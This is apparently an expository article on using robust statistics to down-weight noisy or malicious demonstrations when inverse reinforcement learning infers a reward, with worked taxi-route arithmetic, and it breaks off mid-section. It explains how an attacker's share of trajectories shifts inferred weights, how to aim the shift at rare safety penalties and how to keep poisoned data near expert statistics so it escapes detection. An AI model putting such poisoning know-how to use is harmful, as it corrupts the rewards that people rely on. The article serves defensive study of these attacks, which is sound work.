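# Robust statistics for down-weighting outlier trajectories when learning a reward function from demonstrations

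## How a reward is inferred from demonstrations, and how far a few trajectories can move it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer a goal from recorded behaviour. They take a set of demonstrations, such as the routes taxi drivers took across a city, and produce a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number. The number is high for what the demonstrators seem to want and low for what they seem to avoid. A machine can then plan its own behaviour by maximising that reward. Most IRL methods count every demonstration equally, so a few careless or malicious ones can distort the result. Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay accurate when part of the data is wrong. Researchers have borrowed from it, or reinvented parts of it, to down-weight suspicious demonstrations, which means making them count for less. Whether this is worthwhile depends on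 how much damage a few demonstrations can do, which a page of algebra can estimate fairly well for the standard kind of IRL.

### States, actions and feature counts

IRL takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the road segment a taxi is on. An action is a choice available in that state, such as turning left. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, which is the resulting sequence of states and actions. "Trajectory" and "demonstration" mean the same thing here. A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

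In ordinary reinforcement learning, somebody has to specify the reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving to explain why this is hard. A driver keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, stays away from the kerb and further away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not trust themselves to put numbers on those trade-offs.

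They made the problem manageable by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Somebody lists the quantities that might matter, and only their weights θ are unknown. Adding up the features along a trajectory τ gives its feature counts φ(τ), such as the miles of motorway driven and the number of left turns. Multiplying each count by its weight and summing the results gives the trajectory's total reward, θ·φ(τ). A policy's feature expectations μ are the average feature counts of the trajectories it produces, and its average reward is θ·μ.

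Behaviour cloning is a simpler way to learn from demonstrations. It copies the demonstrator's actions by supervised learning and never infers a reward. Its known weakness is that a small copying error can carry the machine into states that no demonstration covers, where it makes further errors (Alipanah, 2025, *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) compares the statistical guarantees for cloning and IRL. It concludes that, leaving computation aside, IRL is preferable when a few reward weights can explain the expert but the policy itself is hard to write down, and cloning is preferable in the opposite case.

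### From a single best reward to a probability for every trajectory

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem for Markov decision processes and found its central difficulty. Any observed policy is optimal under a large set of rewards, including the useless reward that is zero everywhere. To choose among these rewards, they used the heuristic of picking one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from other policies.

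Abbeel and Ng showed that the machine does not need to find the true weights. If its feature expectations are close to the expert's, its average reward is also close to the expert's, whatever the true weights are, provided they are bounded. Their algorithm finds a reward under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for that reward, and adds that policy to the collection. It repeats these steps until no reward separates the expert from the collection by more than a small tolerance. The algorithm represents the expert only by the average feature counts of the m recorded trajectories, each weighted 1/m, so the guarantee is that the machine will match whatever is in the recordings.

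Real demonstrators are inconsistent, however, and this causes trouble for both approaches. When the behaviour is imperfect, no single optimal policy may match its feature counts; a mixture of policies can, but many different mixtures do, and Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing among them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one. Of all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the average feature counts of the data, take the one with the highest entropy, which is to say the one that commits itself to nothing beyond the match. That distribution has a simple form:

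P(τ) = exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Z(θ), or P(τ) ∝ exp(θ·φ(τ)) for short,

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·φ) over all trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to one. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.7. A poor trajectory is improbable under this model, never impossible, which is why the method (MaxEnt IRL for short) copes with ordinary sloppiness better than its predecessors.

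Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles, with 22 features such as road type and the number of hard left turns. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's route for 78.8% of the distance on average, against 75.3% for a margin-based method and 72.4% for a simple fastest-route rule. Before fitting, they threw out roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, which amounts to down-weighting by hand with weights of zero and one.

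The 2008 formula is exact when the outcome of each action is certain. When outcomes are partly random, it is an approximation, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) notes that it biases the model towards risk-seeking because it attributes the environment's randomness to the demonstrator. A 2010 refinement, maximum causal entropy IRL, counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. This family of methods is still in use. For example, *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) matches feature expectations to study payment fraud. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of inferred route preferences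 from 110 million Google Maps trips.

### Where the equal weights come from

To fit θ, MaxEnt IRL maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. With N trajectories τ₁ to τ_N, the average log-likelihood is

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ θ·φ(τᵢ) − ln Z(θ).

The derivative of ln Z(θ) is the model's own average of φ, so the gradient is

∇L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ φ(τᵢ) − E_θ[φ(τ)],

the data average minus the model average. If the drivers in the data cover more motorway miles than the model does, the weight on motorway miles goes up. Fitting stops when the two averages agree.

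Each trajectory enters this expression once, through φ(τᵢ)/N. The weight 1/N is the same whether the driver was careful, lost or malicious, but a trajectory's influence grows in proportion to the distance between φ(τᵢ) and the model average, so outliers have the most influence. Classical robust estimators cap this kind of influence. The fitted θ depends on the data only through the average feature counts, so two datasets with the same average yield the same reward, even if one comes from a single consistent expert and the other from an expert plus an attacker.

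### Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

Even an accurate average doesn't determine the reward. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does potential shaping, which adds Φ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward at each step, where Φ is any function of the state. Along a trajectory the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the difference between the last state's Φ and the first's, so trajectories that share their endpoints keep the same ranking. (With discounting, Φ(next state) is multiplied by the discount factor.) No amount of data removes this ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the theorem that, without further restrictions on the reward's form, behaviour determines it only up to such a potential.

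MaxEnt IRL removes some of the ambiguity. The zero reward fits only a demonstrator who behaves at random, and the scale of θ reflects how consistently the demonstrator chooses. But *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) points out that rescaling the reward and the assumed noise level together leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so the size of a weight is meaningful only relative to the demonstrator's randomness. Using only a few features often rules out potential shaping as well. Where it doesn't, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the combinations of weights that cannot be identified from behaviour are exactly the directions in which the fitting loss is flat.

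Comparing two inferred rewards number by number is therefore risky, because they may differ greatly and still produce identical behaviour. Rawat and Rust also describe the reverse danger, that two rewards which agree perfectly in the demonstration environment can lead to different behaviour once the environment changes. It is safer to train a policy on the inferred reward (the deployed policy) and score it by the true reward. Experimenters can do this in simulations where they wrote the true reward themselves.

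### The effect of a malicious share

Suppose an attacker supplies a fraction δ of the trajectories. Write μ_E for the expert's feature expectations and μ_A for the attacker's. With plenty of data, the average feature counts of the mixed dataset come to

(1 − δ)μ_E + δμ_A = μ_E + δ(μ_A − μ_E).

On clean data, fitting stops when the model average equals μ_E. On mixed data the model average has to move by a further δ(μ_A − μ_E), and θ has to move far enough to bring that about. In the exponential model, the rate at which the average of φ changes with θ is Cov(φ), the covariance matrix of the feature counts under the model. For a small change Δθ, then, Cov(φ)·Δθ ≈ δ(μ_A − μ_E), which gives

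Δθ ≈ δ·Cov(φ)⁻¹(μ_A − μ_E).

The shift grows with the attacker's share and with the attacker's distance from the expert. It also depends on the inverse covariance, which is large for features that hardly vary under the model, so a slight change in the data moves their weights a long way. When very few trajectories carry information about a feature, those few determine its weight. If the feature never varies, no trajectory carries information about it, the covariance has no inverse, and the weight is arbitrary, which is the ambiguity described earlier.

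Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a bound related to this formula. Close to the correct weights, the error in θ is at most about 1.6 times the error in the average feature counts, when both are scaled by the curvature of the loss. They apply the bound to sampling error in uncorrupted data, but that step of the proof depends only on the size of the error, so it also covers an attacker's contribution. Their squared sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but the attacker's term does not depend on N, so at a fixed δ collecting more trajectories does not reduce it.

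### A worked example with two routes

In the simplest case, a driver chooses between a safe route, with φ = 0, and a risky one, with φ = 1. The model's probability of the risky route is exp(θ)/(1 + exp(θ)), so θ is the log odds of taking it. If an expert takes the risky route 2% of the time, θ = ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.89, a heavy penalty on that route.

Suppose an attacker who always takes the risky route supplies a share δ of the dataset. Then μ_A − μ_E = 0.98 and Cov(φ) = 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, so the linear formula gives a shift of 50δ. The exact shift is ln((1 + 49δ)/(1 − δ)).

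| Malicious share δ | Risky route in the data | Inferred θ | Exact shift | Shift by the linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | −3.89 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | −3.84 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 3.0% | −3.48 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 11.8% | −2.01 | 1.88 | 5.00 |

When one trajectory in a thousand is malicious, the formula is accurate and the shift in θ is small, at 0.05. With 1,000 trajectories, chance variation in the honest data gives θ a standard error of about 0.23, so a shift of that size couldn't be distinguished from chance. With 100,000 trajectories, the standard error falls to about 0.02, and the bias from the same 0.1% share becomes detectable. When 10% are malicious, the penalty almost halves, but the linear formula greatly overestimates the change and predicts a reward of +1.11. The actual effect grows more slowly than the formula predicts because each malicious trajectory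 makes the risky route more common in the fitted model, which raises the covariance and reduces the effect of the next one. The attacker would need about 49% of the data to make the inferred weight positive.

The effect of halving the penalty depends on how the reward is used. A planner that picks the route with the higher reward still chooses the safe one, because −2.01 is below zero. A planner that samples routes from the fitted model takes the risky one nearly six times as often as the expert did. Reusing the penalty elsewhere may reverse the choice of route. If the risky route also saves time worth 3 units on the same scale, the driver avoids it under the clean penalty but takes it under the corrupted one.

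The rarer the behaviour is among experts, the more a given share of malicious trajectories shifts θ. In this example, the linear shift equals δ divided by the expert's rate of taking the risky route. If the expert had split evenly between the two routes, a 10% malicious share would have moved θ by only 0.20. Penalties for things that experts almost never do are the most vulnerable to this shift, and those tend to be the safety penalties.

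### Noise, mistakes and malice

The formula doesn't account for intent. Any group of trajectories with a different average affects the inferred reward, so it helps to distinguish the sources of bad data. Alipanah identifies three: unintentional flaws, such as sensor noise and lapses of attention; strategic behaviour by demonstrators who mislead for their own ends; and sabotage.

Random noise that scatters evenly around the expert's feature counts cancels out in the average and only widens the standard error. But noise often cannot scatter evenly. When the expert avoids the risky route 98% of the time, almost any error is towards risk. If a tenth of the data came from drivers who toss a coin at the junction, θ would rise from −3.89 to −2.62, about two thirds of the increase that determined saboteurs would cause. Honest mistakes usually do less damage. If that tenth came instead from competent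 drivers who end up on the risky route 10% of the time, θ would rise only to −3.55.

Malicious trajectories differ because an attacker chooses μ_A and can aim the shift at the weight that matters most. The attacker can also accept a smaller shift to make the trajectories harder to detect, by keeping their feature counts close to the expert's, as Alipanah's optimised attacks do. Even the crude attack in the two-route example is partly hidden. In a dataset of 1,000 trajectories with δ = 10%, 118 take the risky route, and 18 of those are the expert's own and look identical to the attacker's 100.

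The arithmetic also depends on whether the attacker replaces data or adds to it. Alipanah writes of injecting malicious trajectories, but the experiments hold the dataset at 1,000, so a 10% share means 900 expert trajectories and 100 malicious ones. An outsider who can only add to an open collection leaves all 1,000 expert trajectories in place, so 100 malicious ones make up 9.1% of the total and θ is −2.10 instead of −2.01. This difference is small, and it is smaller still at lower shares. To reach 10% by addition, the attacker has to supply about 111 trajectories for every 1,000 expert ones.

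## Estimators that limit the pull of outliers, 1964 to the present

MaxEnt IRL fits a reward by matching average feature counts, so bad trajectories distort the reward mainly by distorting those averages. Statisticians have studied how to limit the effect of outliers on averages since the 1960s, mostly to deal with measurement errors. Their methods are easiest to understand when applied to a short list of numbers.

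### Seven taxi trips, one of them odd

Suppose seven taxi trips contain 2, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8 and 40 hard left turns. The first six trips average 5 turns, but all seven average 10, which is more than any of the first six contains. The mean is this high because it gives the trip with 40 turns the same weight, 1/7, as every other trip.

The median, the middle value of the sorted list, is 5. A trimmed mean drops an equal number of values from each end and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end leaves 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8, which average 5.6. This average is slightly high because trimming removed the valid 2 along with the 40.

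Deleting outliers and averaging the remaining values can fail because the outliers may go undetected. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, warns that outliers can be hard to recognise without a robust estimate to compare them with, and that several outliers can mask one another. Even a single outlier can mask itself under the common rule of deleting anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. Here the 40 inflates the standard deviation to 13.4, so it lies only 2.2 standard deviations from the mean and the rule keeps it.

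### Huber's loss

The mean is the number T that minimises the sum of squared distances, Σ(xᵢ − T)². The median minimises the sum of absolute distances. Huber (1964), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, proposed minimising Σρ(xᵢ − T) for other loss functions ρ too, and called the results M-estimators. Writing r for a point's distance from the estimate, his preferred loss was

ρ(r) = r²/2 when |r| ≤ c, and c|r| − c²/2 when |r| > c.

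Under squared loss, a point pulls on the estimate in proportion to its distance. Under Huber's loss the pull stops growing at the cut-off c, which amounts to giving each point the weight

w(r) = min(1, c/|r|).

With c = 2, the estimate for the seven trips is 5.5, because the pulls at that value (−2, −1.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 2 and 2) add up to zero. The trip with 40 turns pulls as hard as the trip with 8. The estimate is the mean when c is very large and becomes the median as c shrinks to zero.

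Huber arrived at this loss by asking which estimator has the smallest worst-case variance when a known share δ of otherwise normal data comes from an unknown symmetric distribution. Solving the equation Loh gives for the best cut-off yields 1.95 standard deviations at δ = 1% and 1.14 at δ = 10%. With a cut-off of 1.14, the estimate's variance is 8% higher than the mean's on clean data. With 10% contamination, it is at most 1.49 times the mean's clean-data variance, whereas the mean's own variance has no upper limit.

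An attacker, however, has no reason to place outliers symmetrically. One-sided outliers bias an estimate, and Loh shows that on normal data no estimator that shifts along with the data has a smaller worst-case bias than the median. If 10% of the data are malicious, they can move the median by at most 0.14 standard deviations, however extreme their values. But on clean normal data, the median needs about 57% more observations than the mean for the same precision.

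The user also has to set c in the units of the data, which requires an estimate of how widely the non-outlying points spread. The usual estimate is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. It is 1 turn for the seven trips, and multiplying it by 1.48 makes it comparable to a normal standard deviation. The conventional cut-off c is 1.345 times the scaled value, or about 2 turns here, and it raises the variance on clean normal data by about 5%.

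### Tukey's biweight

Huber's weights never reach zero, so the 40 still drags the estimate up by half a turn. The biweight, which the statistician John Tukey introduced, has weights that do:

w(r) = (1 − (r/c)²)² when |r| < c, and 0 otherwise.

The conventional cut-off for Tukey's biweight is 4.685 times the scale, about 7 turns here, and it also loses about 5% efficiency on clean normal data. The trip with 40 turns gets no weight, so the estimate is 5, the average of the other six trips.

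The biweight seems to be the better estimator only when the outlying trip is very different from the others. The table shows the same calculation with 9 or 400 turns instead of the 40.

| Estimate | Odd trip has 9 turns | 40 turns | 400 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.57 | 10 | 61.4 |
| Median | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped from each end | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Huber, c = 2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
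| Biweight, c = 7 | 5.51 | 5 | 5 |

The biweight leaves a trip with 9 turns more than half its weight, and the trip moves the estimate almost as far as it moves the plain mean. A moderate outlier therefore distorts this estimate more than an extreme one does.

### Iteratively reweighted least squares

The weights depend on the distances, which depend on the estimate, which depends on the weights. Iteratively reweighted least squares gets out of this circle by going round it repeatedly:

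1. Start from a rough estimate, preferably a robust one such as the median.
2. Compute each point's distance from the current estimate.
3. Turn the distances into weights.
4. Take the weighted mean as the new estimate.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate stops moving.

With Huber's weights, the first pass over the seven trips starts from 5 and gives the trip with 40 turns a weight of 2/35. The weighted mean is 5.37, and the following passes give 5.47, 5.49 and 5.50. By then the trip with 2 turns has a weight of 0.57, the trip with 8 has 0.80, the trip with 40 has 0.06, and the others have full weight.

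Huber's loss is convex, so it has no separate valleys to get stuck in, and any starting point here leads to 5.5. The biweight's loss is not convex, and if the procedure starts at 40, the six ordinary trips all lie beyond the cut-off and get zero weight, so the estimate stays at 40. Any method that ignores distant points can settle on the wrong group in this way, as can a reward fitted by the same loop of fitting, scoring and reweighting.

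### Influence function and breakdown point

Frank Hampel, in work from 1968 onwards, supplied the two standard measures of robustness, as *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) recounts. The influence function describes the effect of a tiny amount of contamination. Take an estimator T and an honest distribution F, and mix in a small share t of data located at a single point x:

IF(x) = lim (as t → 0) of [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t,

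where Δₓ puts all its probability on x. For the mean this is x minus the mean, which grows without limit. For the median its size is the same at every x, and only the sign changes. For Huber's estimator it rises and then levels off at the cut-off, and for the biweight it rises and then falls back to zero.

The linear formula for the shift an attack causes in MaxEnt IRL's θ is also an influence function, averaged over the attacker's trajectories and multiplied by δ. This influence function is unbounded, like the mean's.

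The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. In a set of seven trips, one bad trip can do this to the mean, two to the trimmed mean above, and four to the median. As the dataset grows, the median's breakdown point approaches one half, the most anyone can expect, because beyond that the bad data outnumber the good. For simple M-estimators, Loh reproduces the rule of thumb that extrapolating from the influence function is quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and usable up to half of it.

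The breakdown point is a crude measure for IRL because feature counts are usually bounded. In the two-route example, the average of φ always lies between 0 and 1, so an attacker cannot push it to infinity but can still do serious damage.

The classical results also weaken when the unknown is a set of feature weights. In linear regression, a point's pull is the product of its error and the size of its features. Huber's loss limits only the error, so a single point with extreme features can move the fit arbitrarily far. *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) gives the breakdown point for convex losses as 1/N. The breakdown point is higher for non-convex losses such as the biweight, but with p normally distributed features it shrinks roughly as 1/√p. The usual remedy is to also down-weight points with extreme features.

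### Trimmed likelihood

A trimmed mean requires sorting the data, but trajectories have no natural order. Trimmed likelihood instead ranks points by their likelihood under a model. The user fixes the number of points to keep, h, and the method looks for the h points and the parameters that together give the highest likelihood. In practice, it fits the model, ranks the points by likelihood, keeps the top h, and refits. With normal errors, this is least trimmed squares, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984. Loh describes its objective as highly non-convex and the theory of its optimum as largely unknown.

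Keeping the best six of the seven trips removes the trip with 40 turns and gives an estimate of 5. But if the odd trip has 9 turns, the method keeps it and drops the honest trip with 2, because 4, 5, 5, 6, 8 and 9 form a slightly tighter group than the six honest trips. The estimate is then 6.17, worse than the plain mean of 5.57.

On clean normal data, trimmed likelihood that keeps the best-fitting 90% of points raises the variance of the estimated centre by 78%, while an ordinary trimmed mean that drops 5% from each end raises it by less than 3%. Trimmed likelihood does worse because the points it keeps depend on the estimate. When chance shifts the estimate, the kept points shift in the same direction and move it further.

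### Median of means

The median of means splits the data at random into k blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. A single outlier distorts the average of only one block. If the seven trips fall into the blocks (2, 8), (4, 6) and (5, 5, 40), the averages are 5, 5 and 16.7, and their median is 5. The result depends on the split. For example, the blocks (6, 8), (5, 5) and (2, 4, 40) give 7.

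*ℓ₁-regression with Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2018) traces the idea to Nemirovski and Yudin in 1983 and identifies its advantage over truncation as requiring no prior knowledge of the distribution. Much of the later interest in it concerns data that contain extreme values even when no attacker has tampered with them. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) survey this setting in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*.

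When an attacker can corrupt the data, the user needs an upper bound on the number of bad points to choose the number of blocks. De Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, require more than twice as many blocks as bad points, so that the bad points cannot spoil half the blocks even if each lands in a different one. With 1,000 trajectories, 10% of them bad (δ = 10%), that means more than 200 blocks of at most four trajectories each.

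They prove that the error due to the attacker is then of order √δ for any distribution with finite variance, and that no estimator can improve on that order. But for distributions whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the median of means has an error of order δ^(2/3), while a trimmed mean achieves δ√ln(1/δ). Ignoring constants, these errors are 0.046 and 0.021 at δ = 1%. If the data are symmetric, the error of the median of means falls to order δ. On clean data with many blocks of reasonable size, it is about as inefficient as the median.

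### Weighting each point by its probability under the model

Distance from a centre is an awkward way of judging a trajectory, but a model such as MaxEnt IRL already gives every trajectory a probability. In 1998 Basu and colleagues proposed the density power divergence, which uses that probability to set the weights. In the form that Futami, Sato and Sugiyama (2017) use in *Variational Inference based on Robust Divergences*, the fitted parameters satisfy

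(1/N) Σᵢ p_θ(xᵢ)^β s_θ(xᵢ) = E_θ[p_θ(x)^β s_θ(x)],

where p_θ is the model's probability and s_θ is the gradient of its logarithm. For MaxEnt IRL, s_θ(τ) is φ(τ) minus the model's average feature counts. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary maximum likelihood, in which every point has equal weight. With β = 0.5, a trajectory that is 100 times less probable than another has a tenth of its weight. The right-hand side corrects for the weight that rare but honest points lose.

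That correction is often hard to compute because it involves a sum over everything that could have happened. Okuno (2023), in *Minimizing robust density power-based divergences for general parametric density models*, gives an exact formula for exponential-family models, which include the MaxEnt trajectory model when the outcomes of actions are certain. For the MaxEnt model, the formula uses the normalising sum Z at both θ and (1 + β)θ, so it requires one extra planning calculation with a scaled-up reward. For models outside the exponential family, Okuno estimates the correction from random samples and reports that ten samples per step are enough.

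The gamma divergence, which Fujisawa and Eguchi introduced in 2008, also weights points by a power of their probability, but it rescales the weights to add up to one. Katayama, Fujisawa and Drton (2018), in *Robust and sparse Gaussian graphical modeling under cell-wise contamination*, fit it by iterative reweighting from a median-based starting point. They explain that contamination enters the objective only through its average model probability, raised to the power γ. This term is close to zero when the bad data are far from anything likely under the model, so even a large amount of bad data then has little effect, but the term remains when the bad data are close to the good.

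The taxi trips show both cases. With a normal model whose scale is fixed at 1.48 turns and a power of 0.5, the two divergences give the same answer. The weights are 0.89 for a trip one turn from the centre, 0.36 for a trip three turns away, and about 10⁻⁶⁰ for the trip with 40 turns. The estimate is 5 turns, and it rises to 5.30 if the 40-turn trip has 9 turns instead.

The weighting also has no effect when the model can reproduce the contaminated data exactly, because the divergence is smallest at that fit. This matters for simple reward models. In the two-route example, the model can match any frequency of risky trips, so a density-power fit to data with 11.8% risky trips gives the same θ as plain MaxEnt IRL.

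The user chooses the power, and a higher power increases the variance of the estimates on clean data. Nakagawa and Shimizu (2026), in *Robust estimation via γ-divergence for diffusion processes*, derive a variance factor of ((1 + γ)/√(1 + 2γ))³ for the drift of a randomly moving quantity, and the same factor applies to a normal mean. This adds about 1% to the variance at γ = 0.1, 9% at 0.3 and 19% at 0.5. In their simulations, they added noise to 5% of the observations along a path. Maximum likelihood then overestimated the volatility, whose true value was 1, by 1.04 with 50 observations and by 1.41 with 100. The errors of the two divergence methods shrank as the number of observations grew.

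### Why many dimensions are harder

A trajectory has many feature counts, and an attacker can spread a change across all of them. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains why simple methods fail against this. If d features vary independently with standard deviation 1, a typical honest point lies about √d from the mean. An attacker can put bad points at that same distance, all in one direction, so that no bad point is unusually far from the mean.

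With 100 features and δ = 10%, if every malicious trajectory is one standard deviation too high on every feature, its distance from the true mean is 10, the same as an honest trajectory's. The plain average is then off by 0.1 on each feature, or 1.0 in total. The coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each feature separately, is worse, with an error of 0.14 on each feature, or 1.4 in total. In general, its error can grow as δ√d. The geometric median, which minimises the total distance to all the points, can fail in the same way.

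Medians can also give reward inference a target that is impossible to match. If a third of drivers take each of three routes, the median count for each route is zero, which describes a driver who takes no route. A weighted average of real trajectories avoids this problem.

Some estimators have errors that do not grow with the number of features, d. One is the Tukey median, a point chosen to be central in every direction at once. Its error on normal data has the best possible order, but computing it is NP-hard, which in practice rules it out for more than a few features.

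Giving each trajectory a single weight also wastes more good data as the number of features grows. Katayama and colleagues point out that traditional methods down-weight an entire observation even when only one of its entries is bad. If each of 100 features has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 63% of trajectories will contain at least one error.

### Filtering along directions of excess variance

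In 2016 Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart found an efficient way around the problem. An attacker who supplies a share δ of the points and moves the mean by a distance s has to place those points, on average, s/δ away in the direction of the shift. They then add at least δ(s/δ)² = s²/δ to the variance in that direction. A harmful shift can therefore be detected from the variance, without identifying any single bad point. Bad points scattered in random directions add less variance in any one direction, but their effects on the mean largely cancel out.

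The version of the filter in Loh's course works by reweighting:

1. Give all points equal weight.
2. Compute the weighted mean and covariance matrix, and find the direction v with the largest variance.
3. If that variance is below a limit C, stop and return the weighted mean.
4. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean along v.
5. Multiply each point's weight by 1 − (its score)/(the highest score), and return to step 2.

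In the 100-feature example, the variance along the attacker's direction is 9.9 instead of 1. Each malicious trajectory scores 81, while honest ones score about 2 on average. One round removes the malicious trajectories, reduces the total weight of the honest ones by about 2.5%, and leaves the mean off by about 0.03, apart from sampling error.

The filter is allowed to remove good points as long as it removes at least as much bad data. Diakonikolas and Kane describe randomized versions that delete points outright, which tend to be faster in practice because reweighting may eliminate only one point per round. In the experiments in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), the errors of all the earlier methods grew with the number of dimensions, while the filter's error stayed almost indistinguishable from ordinary sampling noise.

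If C is set correctly, the filter stops at the first check on clean data and returns the plain mean, so it loses no accuracy. But setting C requires knowing how much honest trajectories vary. *Communication-efficient distributed eigenspace estimation with arbitrary node failures* (2022) notes that the error grows with the upper limit the user supplies, and gives a version that searches over a range of limits with modest overhead.

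### How the error depends on δ

No amount of data or computing removes the error entirely. Diakonikolas and Kane explain this using two normal distributions whose means differ by an amount of order δ. An attacker can add different contamination to each so that the two mixtures are identical, and nobody can tell which mean was the true one. If the uncontaminated data can have heavier tails, the attacker can imitate or erase the tails, and the two means can be further apart and still be indistinguishable.

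| Assumption about the honest data | Best possible order of error | At δ = 1% | At δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, covariance known | δ | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Tails no heavier than normal, covariance known | δ√ln(1/δ) | 0.021 | 0.15 |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√δ | 0.10σ | 0.32σ |

The first two rows are in standard deviations, and all the figures leave out constant factors. Filtering achieves the figures in the second and third rows. For normal data it also achieves δ√ln(1/δ), and Diakonikolas and Kane cite evidence that no efficient algorithm can do better when the attacker can inspect the data and replace points. If the attacker can only add points, a more elaborate filter achieves an error of order δ. The second row requires on the order of d/δ² trajectories, and the third roughly d/δ. With d = 22 features, as in the taxi study, and δ = 10%, that is 2,200 and 220 trajectories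 before constant factors.

The third row is usually the relevant one for demonstrations. Feature counts often have natural limits, so heavy tails may not be a problem, but nobody knows the expert's covariance matrix in advance. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, report that for a general unknown covariance, filtering and reweighting methods reach only the √δ rate, even when the data have lighter tails. They also cite evidence that efficient algorithms can't improve on this rate without far more data. The rate requires few assumptions. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, proved that if the uncorrupted data have a finite covariance, iterative filtering comes close to the best possible error with a very small chance of failure.

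The methods that Oliveira and colleagues analyse limit how much weight the algorithm can remove, instead of using a variance limit. The user sets a trimming number slightly above the number of bad points. For example, with 1,000 trajectories, 100 of them malicious, 116 is a valid setting for a 1% chance of failure. Their guarantee holds only while the trimmed share is below one third, and their experiments showed the same threshold. Earlier work had found that above one third, the reweighting can settle on an answer arbitrarily far from the best one.

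All of this assumes a known upper limit on δ. Huber's best cut-off and the number of blocks in a median of means both depend on that guess. Luo and Gao (2026) worked out how not knowing δ affects a confidence interval for a single mean. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) is, by its own account, the first systematic study of the same question in many dimensions. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) suggests restricting the form of the contamination, because Huber's model allows any form and is therefore quite pessimistic. Such restrictions have improved the guarantees in specific settings, but little is known about them in high dimensions.

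## Inferring the reliability of each action along with the reward, from 2014

In 2014, Zheng, Liu and Ni's *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* introduced an IRL method that estimates the reward and the reliability of each demonstrated action together, so that each estimate can correct the other. The method judges each action by how sensible it is under the reward inferred so far, whereas density-power methods weight a trajectory by its probability under the fitted model.

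### A confidence parameter inside the likelihood

The method extends Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced in 2007. Bayesian IRL starts from a prior belief about the reward and updates it with each of the expert's actions, which produces a probability for every possible reward instead of a single best one. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In the form Zheng and colleagues use, the probability of an action under a reward R is

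P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(αQ(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions available in that state. Unlike MaxEnt IRL, this formula treats each action separately.

Ramachandran and Amir describe α as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well, and they use one fixed value for all the data. But α also affects how much weight each action gets. If the expert chooses between two actions and the chosen one is better by d under the current reward, the derivative of the action's log-likelihood with respect to d is α/(1 + exp(αd)). This derivative measures how strongly the action affects the reward estimate. If the chosen action is 4 units worse under the current reward (d = −4), the derivative is 0.98 at α = 1 and only 0.06 at α = 0.1. At α = 0 all actions are equally probable under every reward, so the demonstration has no effect.

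For actions that already fit well, α acts only roughly like a weight, because lowering it can increase the pull. At d = 4, halving α from 1 to 0.5 raises the pull from 0.02 to 0.06, since a less reliable expert needs a larger gap between the actions to choose correctly as often.

### A prior that expects a few very bad actions

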